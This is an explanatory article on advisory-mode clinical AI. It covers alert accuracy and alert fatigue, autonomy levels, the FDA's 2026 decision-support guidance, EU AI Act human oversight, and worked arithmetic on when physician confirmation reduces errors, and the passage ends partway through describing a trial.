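# Clinical AI that only advises: physician confirmation, disclosed uncertainty and escalation

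## How a computer's advice reaches a clinician

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations during care. The simplest kind warns a doctor that the patient is allergic to the drug on the screen. Newer kinds estimate a patient's chance of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or suggest a diagnosis in prose. Many of these systems run in advisory mode, which means a clinician must accept, change or reject each recommendation before anyone acts. This decision is called confirmation, and a decision not to follow the recommendation is called an override.

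Developers built the first clinical decision support (CDS) systems more than forty years ago, and by 2017 over 90% of hospitals and 80% of clinics in the United States had electronic records with some form of CDS, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Most CDS is built into computerised order entry, the screens on which clinicians order drugs and tests. There it reliably prevents prescribing errors, but it may not reduce the total harm that drugs do, because it doesn't prevent mistakes made after the prescription. There is less evidence that CDS improves diagnosis.

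### From the record to the patient

A doctor on a hospital ward might pick digoxin, a heart drug, for a patient whose last blood test showed low potassium, which makes digoxin more dangerous. The result is in the record, but the doctor may not have looked at it today.

When the doctor selects the drug, the record system can call a separate program, the decision service. HL7, a standards body for health data, publishes a specification for this exchange called CDS Hooks. A "hook" is a defined point in the clinician's work at which the record system calls the service, such as opening a patient's record, selecting an order or signing it. The service's answer comes back as a "card". According to MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, the service requests the patient data it needs, receives them in a standard format, processes them and returns its cards, which the record system displays.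 The exchange is the same whether the service applies one rule about potassium or runs a model with hundreds of inputs. HL7 specifies that the *order-select* hook comes after the clinician chooses the order and before they sign it, so the potassium warning can arrive while the prescription is still a draft.

The doctor is the first person who can stop a mistake, by changing the order after seeing the card or by declining to sign it. Everyone involved after that can also query the order. AHRQ's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019) divides the route from decision to patient into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. With paper prescriptions, a clerk or pharmacist has to read and interpret what the doctor wrote. A pharmacist checks for interactions and allergies before releasing the drug. In a hospital, a nurse usually gives the drug and must make sure the right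 patient gets the right drug at the right time. At home, the patient or a relative does this.

For much clinical advice, the clinician who reads it is the only dependable check, because a pharmacist can only question an order that exists. If bad advice leads to a wrong dose, the pharmacist may catch the error. But if the software fails to flag a patient with sepsis, or the doctor dismisses a correct warning and orders nothing, the pharmacy receives no prescription. The same is true of advice to send a patient home.

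An alert's effect also depends on how hard the screen makes it to carry on. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a retrospective study at one specialty hospital, found that mandatory alerts stopped 96.91% of the prescriptions they flagged and warnings stopped 54.2%. Reminders stopped only 0.99%, too few to serve as much of a check. Some of the difference must come from the prescriptions themselves, because the hospital used different alert levels for different kinds of problem.

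### Three kinds of advice

Rule-based alerts are the oldest kind and still the most familiar. Someone writes a rule in advance, such as one that shows a warning if the record lists a penicillin allergy and the order is for a penicillin. The same inputs always produce the same alert, and anyone who can read the rule can see why it fired. Rules miss situations their writers did not foresee, but their typical fault is firing when the condition is true but clinically irrelevant. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes several cases. One alert, meant to help nurses arrange suicide assessments, relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's standing problem list when it should have used the reason for admission. Another asked physicians to verify a new patient's home medications, and fired if they opened the task before the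 pharmacists had finished their part. A third appeared by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

Developers build a machine-learning risk score by giving a program many old records along with what happened to each patient. The program works out how to weight the inputs to predict the outcome, and it produces a number, such as a 12% chance of sepsis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists the characteristic errors: bias in the training data, shortcuts (the model relies on something that merely accompanied the disease in the old records), and proxy labels (the developers trained the model on a convenient stand-in for the outcome they cared about). Scores can also become less accurate as the patients or the hospital's habits change. One sepsis model already in clinical use reached an area under the curve of only 0.63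 when outside researchers tested it. This means it would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Staff had not noticed the problem in routine use, which is unsurprising because a single score of 12% looks the same whether the model is good or poor.

The third kind is advice from a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces free-text answers. The clinician enters a case and receives a list of possible diagnoses or a management plan, usually with reasons. An LLM can handle questions that no rule-writer anticipated. It can also state false facts or cite papers that don't exist, as fluently as it gives correct answers, and a small change in how the clinician words the case may change the reply. Some of these errors are easy to catch, such as a plan that contradicts the patient's chart, but others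 can be caught only by a reader who already knows the answer. The reasons given help only partly, because the model generates them too and they may not reflect how it reached the recommendation.

### How often an alert is right

Five terms describe how well these systems perform. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease for whom the system gives an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease for whom it gives no alert. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. The other two, decision threshold and calibration, concern the score behind the alert and are explained below.

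Suppose a hospital runs a system on 10,000 patients, of whom 2% have the disease. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No disease | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The system finds 160 of the 200 sick patients. It also flags 10% of the 9,800 healthy ones, which is 980 people. So 160 of 1,140 alerts are right, a positive predictive value of about 14%, or one in seven. In general:

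positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. Here that is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098), or 0.14.

The imaginary product's accuracy is not unusually poor. Sánchez reports that an autonomous system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity in a prospective trial with 900 people. Most of the imaginary product's alerts are false because only 2% of patients have the disease. With 49 healthy patients for every sick one, a small error rate among the healthy produces more alerts than a high success rate among the sick. On a ward where 20% of patients have the disease, the same software gives 1,600 true alerts and 800 false ones, so two alerts in three are right. A predictive value measured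 at one hospital therefore may not hold at the next. A hospital can measure its own by first running the system in shadow mode, on live cases but with the output hidden from the treating clinicians.

The decision threshold is the score at which the system gives an alert. If the hospital raises it, fewer healthy patients trigger alerts, but more sick patients go unflagged. If the higher threshold raises specificity to 98% and lowers sensitivity to 60%, the system gives 120 true alerts and 196 false ones, so 38% of alerts are right. It also misses 80 sick patients, up from 40. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better model or better data.

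A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases it gives an 80% probability turn out as predicted. A model can distinguish sick patients from healthy ones and still be poorly calibrated. For example, a model might rank every patient correctly by risk but double each probability, so that an alert set to fire at 20% fires when the real risk is 10%. A doctor who takes these probabilities at face value will overtreat. The doctor cannot detect the error from one patient, who either develops the disease or does not. Detecting it requires the outcomes of many patients with similar scores.

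### Alert fatigue

Because 14% of the alerts are correct, six in seven of those a clinician sees are for patients who do not have the disease. A clinician who dismissed every alert unread would be right 86% of the time but would miss all 160 patients the system had found.

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts after many have been unhelpful. AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) attributes it to the number of alerts, and says the problem is worse because the vast majority of alerts from order-entry systems have no clinical consequence, so clinicians should usually ignore them. Clinicians in one study of Veterans Affairs primary care received more than 100 alerts a day, and the bedside monitors on 66 intensive-care beds at an academic hospital generated more than 2 million in a month. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding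 alerts can become a habit, leading clinicians to override true ones too. AHRQ reports that a teenager in hospital received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the ordering doctor to ignore the alerts.

The cause of alert fatigue is less clear. According to AHRQ's primer, fatigue grows with exposure to alerts. But a 2017 study of primary care clinicians, which AHRQ summarises separately, found more overrides when a single patient set off several alerts, and no link with overall workload or with repeats of the same alert. If that holds elsewhere, a hospital would reduce overrides more by cutting the number of alerts per patient than by reducing clinicians' workload. Developers, however, have been reluctant to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient is then harmed without a warning, while an extra false alert has little consequence for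 them.

### Why a clinician stands in between

With error rates like these, few hospitals would want an alert to start treatment by itself. A clinician can examine the patient, ask questions and learn things that the record does not contain, including what the patient wants. Having a clinician make the decision also gives the hospital a named person who answers for it. Sánchez points out that an identified, licensed clinician is responsible for an unassisted decision, whereas the developer, the hospital and the user share responsibility for an algorithm's output.

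US regulators rely on the clinician too. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption because clinicians are unlikely to have time for this review. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself, which it expects to worsen under time pressure.

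Confirmation improves on the raw output only to the extent that the clinician accepts right advice more often than wrong advice. Time and access to the reasons for the advice help with this but do not guarantee it. Suppose a doctor acts on half of the 1,140 alerts with no idea which are right. On average, the doctor will act on 80 true alerts and 490 false ones. The doctor responds to half as many false alarms, but only half as many sick patients get treatment, and the share of correct actions is still 14%.

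Clinicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning that met his criteria. In it, physicians worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2023. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%, so the physicians who had access to it got almost none of the benefit that its own score would suggest. This is a single trial, using written cases and a model that is now old, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems or to a ward.

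## What counts as advisory mode, in practice and in law

In advisory mode, nobody acts on a recommendation until a clinician accepts it. The clinician must therefore see the advice in time to use it and be free to reject it. Under a strict definition, the clinician must also start the action. For example, a doctor might read "consider a lower dose of vancomycin" (an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys) and then type a new prescription.

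In shadow mode, the treating clinician doesn't see the software's output and so has nothing to confirm. Care goes on as it would without the software. Hospitals can lose this separation by accident. If a researcher reading the log spots an alarming result and phones the ward, the software has affected that patient's care. The separation is also lost if doctors can open the scores in the patient's record. A shadow run can't show what clinicians would do with the advice, because they never see it.

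Software can also prepare the action by filling in the new vancomycin order for the doctor to check and sign. A clinician still confirms each case, so the limits of confirmation apply as much as in advisory mode. But the doctor checks the order instead of writing it, and can sign it without working out the dose.

Software can also act without case-by-case approval. A hospital committee might let it lower the dose for any patient whose kidney function falls below a set value, so that nobody decides about the individual patient. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) argues for letting AI act alone on a defined subset of cases. According to the paper, AI tools now mostly have a purely supportive role, in one of two workflows. In the sequential workflow, the clinician reviews the case before seeing the AI's output. In the concurrent workflow, the clinician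 has the output from the start. Both are advisory because the clinician makes the final decision, but only the sequential workflow lets the clinician form an independent opinion to compare with the advice.

### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes a five-level scale. The vancomycin examples in the table do not come from the article.

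| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays the patient's kidney function beside the hospital's dosing guideline. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends a lower dose, and the doctor writes the order. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It drafts the lower-dose order, and the doctor signs it. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It lowers the dose itself, within limits the hospital set in advance. |
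| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the dose over several days and adapts its plan as the patient changes. |

One of the two most important boundaries is the line between A1 and A2, which Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary. Software crosses it when it prepares something that could be carried out unchanged, such as a complete order. Before release, a person must give authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. Read strictly, this rules out treating a doctor's silence as authorisation, because silence is not explicit. It also rules out signing without reading, which is not informed, and signing once for a whole batch of patients, which is not specific to any of them.

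The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the software carries out the action without anyone authorising that case at the time. A standing approval does not count as authorisation for a particular case.

*Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises an older scale that makes the difference easier to see, the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten levels of automation. At level 5, the system carries out its preferred action if the user approves. At level 6, the user has a limited time to veto it. The two could look almost identical on a screen, with the same draft order and buttons. But if a nurse calls the doctor away to another bed, a level 5 system holds the order until the doctor approves it, while at level 6 the patient gets the drug once the time runs out. On Liu and Liu's test, level 5 therefore belongs with A2 and level 6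 with A3.

Liu and Liu classify each task and its action within a hospital's workflow, rather than the whole product. One product might recommend a diagnosis (A1), draft the blood test orders (A2) and send the patient an appointment reminder by itself (A3), so a hospital that asks only whether the product is advisory will get a misleading answer.

The level depends on who has authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. Liu and Liu also record how strongly the output influences the decision, how far ahead its effects reach, and whether its scope can change, but these features don't affect the level. This keeps the classification simple, but an A1 system can in practice determine what happens to the patient. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* uses the term "effective decision influence" for this. It argues that a nominally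 advisory recommendation carries substantial ethical weight if clinicians routinely defer to it, if it determines who gets treatment, or if the institution makes it hard to deviate from it. A score that surgeons may ignore is advisory in name only if the hospital's committee uses it to decide who is eligible for surgery.

Liu and Liu's scale is a proposal, which they apply to documented systems and invented scenarios. They say independent researchers still need to test whether different assessors would agree on the levels. Others use the terms differently. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, the "advisory" level requires the dentist's explicit approval and allows no independent execution. A treatment plan drafted by software and approved by a dentist seems to fit that level, but Liu and Liu might classify it as A2. A product that a vendor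 calls advisory may therefore draft orders or may not.

Liu and Liu expect A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some uses, and they don't treat a higher level as progress. For each deployment, they want a written list of what the software may do and under which conditions, and a document that ties this authority to evidence from the site. If those conditions aren't met, the hospital withholds the action, moves it down a level or suspends it.

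### Four hard cases

A pre-filled order that needs one click is A2. The click is explicit and concerns one patient, but it does not show what the doctor looked at first, so it cannot establish whether the decision was informed. Pre-filling also changes which response is easiest. A doctor can ignore a bare recommendation with no work and has to write an order to accept it, whereas accepting a pre-filled order takes one click, fewer than correcting the dose. If a doctor signs thirty prepared refills at once, then whatever the hospital calls the arrangement, it is closer to A3, because the authorisation is no longer case by case.

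A tool that only reorders a worklist does so without anyone approving each move, although a radiologist still reads every scan and gets at most a hint about the diagnosis. If forty scans are waiting and the radiologist reads one every six minutes, moving a scan from fifth place to thirty-fifth adds three hours to that patient's wait. That delay matters a great deal to someone with a bleed in the brain. So although one could argue that the order of a queue isn't a clinical action, it makes more sense to count the reordering as delegated action and the reading as advisory or unaided. Putting the tool back in advisory mode would require someone to approve the new order before it takes effect.

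Some alerts block the screen until the clinician acknowledges them. The acknowledgement proves only that the alert appeared. It becomes a confirmation if the clinician can choose between following the advice, changing the order and going ahead as planned. If the only button is "OK", the log doesn't show what the clinician decided. With other alerts, the software blocks the order and the doctor cannot override it. Withholding a drug also affects the patient, so the block is a delegated action unless another person can lift it, even though the doctor was at the screen throughout.

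The hardest case is software that reassures doctors by giving no alert. In the invented hospital of the previous section, the software gave no alert for 8,860 patients, 40 of whom had the disease. That is about one in 220, compared with one in 50 among all patients, so a doctor has some reason to feel reassured. Suppose doctors working without the software would have found 20 of those 40 patients, but find only 10 once they rely on the software to alert them. Ten more patients then go undiagnosed because of the software, and the log contains no override or signature for any of them. Advisory mode protects patients only from bad alerts, because without an alert the doctor has no recommendation to accept or reject. A hospital could have the software display its negative results, such as "sepsis risk 0.4%", which would give the clinician a statement to disagree with but would also add thousands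 of messages.

### The American exemption

American law draws its line somewhere else. The question for a developer is whether the software is a medical device. To qualify for the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act, it must meet all four of these criteria:

1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (an instrument that tests samples such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system (such as the leads of a heart monitor).
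2. The developer intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, about the patient or of a general kind, such as studies and guidelines.
3. The developer intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The developer intends it to let this professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

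The first two criteria concern the software's input data. A potassium result from the laboratory is medical information, whereas continuous glucose monitor readings are a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. In the 2026 guidance, it says that routine vital signs from separate visits generally aren't a pattern, but it treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as one.

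Criterion 3 excludes software for patients and their families. The FDA also reads it as requiring software to offer options, such as a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat, rather than a single specific instruction.

The exemption and advisory mode overlap only in part. The FDA lists the previous section's example, a warning about low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, as exempt if it also meets criterion 4. A sepsis alarm is a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. Both are advisory because a doctor decides what to do. Software that reads an X-ray fails the first criterion even if radiologists check each result. Hospitals can still use software that counts as a device, but the FDA can require its developer to meet device rules, which may include a review before sale.

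### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA replaced its September 2022 final guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new text with a small correction on January 29. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Cooley, calls the updates incremental. This is fair for most products, but it understates the change for software that gives a single recommendation.

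Under the 2022 version of the guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), software that gave a specific output or directive failed criterion 3. The FDA counted a risk score or probability for a particular disease as a specific output, so a developer could not avoid device status by replacing "this patient has heart disease" with "18% risk". Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives a single recommendation still fails criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to use enforcement discretion, meaning it won't enforce the device requirements. The software is still legally a device, so its developer depends on a policy that the FDA can withdraw, whereas software that meets all four criteria is exempt by statute.

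An earlier FDA draft already had a category for enforcement discretion, but the agency removed it in the 2022 final version, according to an article in the National Law Review.

The FDA marks the limits with pairs of examples. It does not intend to enforce the rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours or uses genetic data with no established relevance. Software may recommend a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, but not if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. It may assign a patient with chronic back pain to a surgeon or to conservative treatment, but not a patient with acute back pain after an accident.

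It is unclear who decides that only one option is appropriate, and the FDA does not explain how it will judge this, according to another article in the National Law Review. The examples don't help much, because doctors often have more than one reasonable antibiotic to choose from and often disagree about whether to treat a bad back with surgery or conservatively. Only one example includes something like a test. Software that suggests possible diagnoses may give just one if the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the FDA accepts a developer's own view of what is appropriate, most software that gives a single recommendation on a non-urgent question could qualify. If it instead requires that no competent doctor would choose differently, few products will qualify, and doctors would have little need for their advice.

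Software for time-critical decisions is still a device under the FDA's 2026 guidance. In 2022, it failed criteria 3 and 4. In 2026, the FDA removed time pressure as a ground for failing criterion 3 but kept it under criterion 4, and software must meet all four criteria to avoid being a device. The January 6 text still mentioned time pressure under criterion 3, a suspected oversight according to the National Law Review article, and the January 29 correction deleted the mention. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the slides of an FDA webinar, confirms that time pressure still counts under criterion 4 and gives this as the reason the 24-hour cardiovascular prediction fails.

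The FDA doesn't say how many hours make a decision time-critical. It accepts estimates of the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not predictions of death during the operation or hospital stay meant to trigger immediate action. It also treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, without saying what period the prediction covers. A developer whose score covers the next two weeks cannot tell from these examples whether the FDA would treat it as time-critical.

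The FDA also relaxed its advice on what developers should tell clinicians about the method. In 2022 it recommended a summary of the logic or methods behind the software's recommendations. It now recommends a summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user, which could include the logic or methods. It also recommends putting the information that matters most for the decision first and not overloading the reader. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a much stronger emphasis on usability. A busy doctor is more likely to read a short explanation, but it may leave out the detail that would have exposed a mistake.

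### Automation bias in the FDA's text

Lawyers disagree about what the new guidance does with automation bias. *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, a law firm's commentary on JD Supra, says the FDA removed its discussion of automation and time pressure, so that more software falls outside the definition of a device. The National Law Review article says the FDA added language on both subjects to criterion 4. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says the FDA highlights automation bias, especially when time is short.

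The disagreement arises because the FDA moved most of the discussion from criterion 3, where it stood in 2022, to criterion 4, and left none of it under criterion 3. The moved text includes the warning about urgency. It distinguishes errors of commission (following incorrect advice) from errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt came). The FDA considers both the level of automation and the time pressure when it decides whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The JD Supra commentary is therefore right about criterion 3 but wrong if read as covering the whole guidance.

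In 2022 the FDA wrote that automation bias may be more likely if software gives a single output instead of a list, because the user is more likely to accept it without considering other information. The FDA removed this statement in 2026, in the same revision that accommodated single recommendations, and gave no evidence there that the earlier concern was mistaken.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

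Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (usually the developer) must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider builds them into the system or specifies them for the deployer, such as a hospital, to carry out.

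Under Article 14, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, "in particular" when the system gives information or recommendations for people's decisions, which is almost exactly what advisory mode means.

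Article 14 requires people to approve each output only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers did not write such a rule for medicine, so a system at level A3 could probably comply if somebody monitors it and can reverse or stop what it does. The FDA's exemption is stricter in this respect, since it covers only software that leaves the decision to a professional. But software has to meet that condition only to avoid regulation, while Article 14 applies to systems that are already regulated.

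Article 26(2) also makes the hospital, as deployer, responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support, according to *EU AI Act Human Oversight*, an unofficial guide. Authority is easy to overlook. A junior doctor who understands a model's weaknesses still can't oversee it if the department expects doctors to explain themselves whenever they override the advice but not when they follow it.

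There is still no settled way to check any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that it remains hard to define when oversight is "effective", when overseers recognise automation bias, or when they understand a system's limits well enough. For example, a hospital could keep the attendance list from a training session on automation bias, which would document that staff had heard of the bias without showing that they resist it.

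The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review reported that month that the new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, including medical devices, so the duty in Article 14 starts for medical devices on that date.

### Does a chance to review prevent reliance?

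The American exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for advice will not rely primarily on that advice. Criterion 4 concerns whether the developer intends the software to make this review possible, so a product could meet it even if every doctor who used it accepted every recommendation without reviewing the basis.

Two of the FDA's examples show how much the criterion depends on disclosure. In both, software analyses a database of clinical studies to rank treatments for a patient, with one ranking approved chemotherapy drugs and the other depression treatments. The chemotherapy software is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression software does neither, so it is a device. However, an oncologist who doesn't read the reports relies on the ranking just as much as a psychiatrist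 using the depression software.

If the ranking draws on eight studies and each takes ten minutes to assess, a proper review takes 80 minutes for one patient. The FDA notes that the use isn't time-critical and that the intended professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training", but most clinics don't have 80 minutes to spare. The FDA excludes urgent decisions because they leave too little time for review, and the same problem applies, to a lesser degree, in a full afternoon of routine appointments.

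The premise holds better for some errors than for others. The FDA wants the software to identify its inputs and flag missing or corrupted data. If a vancomycin recommendation rests on last week's kidney test and the patient has got much worse since, a doctor can see the date and reject the advice in seconds. But a doctor can't tell from reading about this patient that the model gives too much weight to age. An LLM's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so a clinician can review them carefully, find them sound, and still not have reviewed the basis for the recommendation.

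One practical argument for the FDA's approach is that a regulator can inspect what a product displays before anyone buys it, while what doctors do with the display varies between hospitals and may change over time. Requiring disclosure also gives developers a reason to document their data and validation, which helps hospitals choose a product even if their doctors never read the documentation. But disclosure does not measure how much doctors rely on the product. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* observes that existing frameworks do not clearly define what level of review remains meaningful as systems take on more of the work.

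Reliance can be measured more directly. The FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to check whether their product meets criterion 4. Such a test could include cases in which the advice is wrong, with all the recommended information on the screen, and count how many clinicians follow the advice anyway. Researchers have run experiments with deliberately wrong advice, but the FDA does not require one for the exemption.

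## What a physician's confirmation can catch

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, a type of white blood cell. To diagnose it, a pathologist examines a smear of bone marrow, and under the World Health Organization's criteria at least 10% of the cells must be plasma cells descended from one abnormal cell. Suppose software classifies the cells in a smear and reports 12%, but the true figure is 8%. The pathologist has a chance of noticing the error only if they look at the smear and judge the doubtful cells before clicking "confirm". The log entry is the same if they just read the number and click.

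### What a check requires

To check the software's output, the pathologist needs separate evidence, which here means the smear. A marked-up image can show which cells the software counted, but an explanation or confidence figure comes from the same model and will often share its mistake. The pathologist also needs time to look and enough skill to recognise a plasma cell. But Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, points out that even experienced haematologists disagree about borderline cells, sometimes enough to change the diagnosis. For some smears, then, nobody can say with confidence whether the software was right.

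The pathologist must also be free to disagree. Gitau recommends interfaces that make disagreement easy, and explicit, documented confirmation. These recommendations are compatible only if the hospital asks for the same documentation whether the pathologist agrees or disagrees.

*From model failure to system harm*, a paper on the safety of healthcare AI, draws a similar list from recent work on oversight. According to this work, oversight takes more than a clinician's presence. The clinician also needs the knowledge to judge the output, room to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene.

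### Four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the clinician follows or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. In this illustration, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong.

| | Clinician follows | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice (900) | 855 correct actions | 45 errors (under-reliance) |
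| Wrong advice (100) | 40 errors (over-reliance) | 60 correct actions |

The clinician catches 60 of the wrong recommendations and acts correctly in those cases, but also rejects 45 right ones and acts wrongly. Together with the 40 wrong recommendations the clinician accepts, that makes 85 errors. Carrying out every recommendation automatically would have led to 100 errors, so confirmation prevents a net 15.

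If the clinician catches only 30 of the wrong recommendations and still rejects 45 right ones, the total is 70 + 45 = 115 errors. The hospital would have done better without the confirmation step, or with a clinician who clicked "confirm" every time without looking, since either would leave the total at 100. The hospital could hardly tell this from its log, which would contain 105 overrides if the clinician catches 60 wrong recommendations and 75 if the clinician catches 30, because neither count shows how many overrides were justified.

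In general:

errors after confirmation = wrong recommendations − wrong ones caught + right ones rejected

Confirmation reduces errors only if the clinician rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones. Right recommendations usually far outnumber wrong ones, so rejecting even a small share of them can offset many of the errors caught. The clinician in the table rejects only 5% of the right recommendations, but must catch more than 45% of the wrong ones for confirmation to reduce errors.

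The balance also depends on how often the software is wrong. The next table varies only that rate and keeps the same clinician, who catches 60% of wrong advice and rejects 5% of right advice.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Wrong ones caught | Right ones rejected | Errors after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 35 | 155 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |

Confirmation roughly halves the number of errors when the software is poor, but nearly triples it, from 20 to 57, when the software is very good. Clinicians would probably learn to reject less of the advice if the software was rarely wrong, so the figure of 57 illustrates a risk rather than predicting the outcome. But to match the error rate of the best software in the table while still catching 60% of its mistakes, they could reject only 12 of its 980 correct recommendations.

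These calculations assume that every recommendation is clearly right or wrong. They also assume that a clinician who rejects wrong advice then does the right thing, but a doctor who notices that a dose is too high may pick one that is too low. Finally, they count every rejection of right advice as an error, although another treatment is often acceptable.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful, which can change whether the clinician's check appears to help. Suppose following wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, because the wrong advice leads to an overdose and the right advice would only have brought a test forward by a day. Following all 100 of the software's wrong recommendations would then cause 500 units of harm. The clinician who catches only 30 of them and rejects 45 right ones reduces this to (70 × 5) + 45 = 395, despite making 115 errors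 rather than 100.

The example also leaves out the clinician working without software. If that clinician would make 150 errors in the same 1,000 cases, 85 and 115 are both improvements. A hospital should compare the team with the unaided clinician when deciding whether to buy the software, and with the software alone when deciding whether to keep the confirmation step.

The number of wrong recommendations a clinician can catch depends partly on whether the clinician and the software make mistakes on the same patients. If a clinician were wrong in 15% of cases, and those mistakes were unrelated to the software's, the clinician would know the right answer in about 85 of every 100 cases where the software was wrong. But an unusual illness or a missing test result can mislead both, and the clinician then agrees with the software's mistake even after an honest check.

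### What clinicians do with good advice

Several studies suggest that clinicians disregard much of the correct advice they receive from AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI model alone distinguished abnormal from normal X-rays better than 78% of the radiologists, but showing radiologists its output did not improve their accuracy on average. The researchers attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the output less weight than its accuracy justified.

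In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for treatment plans. They asked 250 physicians from 98 institutions to write plans for difficult lung cancer cases and scored each plan from 0 to 100 on how many of an expert panel's requirements it met. The physicians averaged 53 unaided, 61 with a tool that retrieved reference material, and 66 with an AI system. The AI system's own plans, in the same format, scored 19 points higher than the plans physicians wrote with its help. The 19-point gap may overstate what the physicians lost, because the score rewards writing a requirement down, and specialists may not write down things they would do anyway. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the system.

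The gap isn't universal. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found only that clinicians using an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone, and described the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

Clinicians can also be quite ready to change their minds. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, with the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about risk, urgency and treatment, using any resource except an LLM. After each answer, they received advice from GPT-4 and could change their answer. For two questions everyone saw the same prepared advice, and for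 the other two they could question the model themselves.

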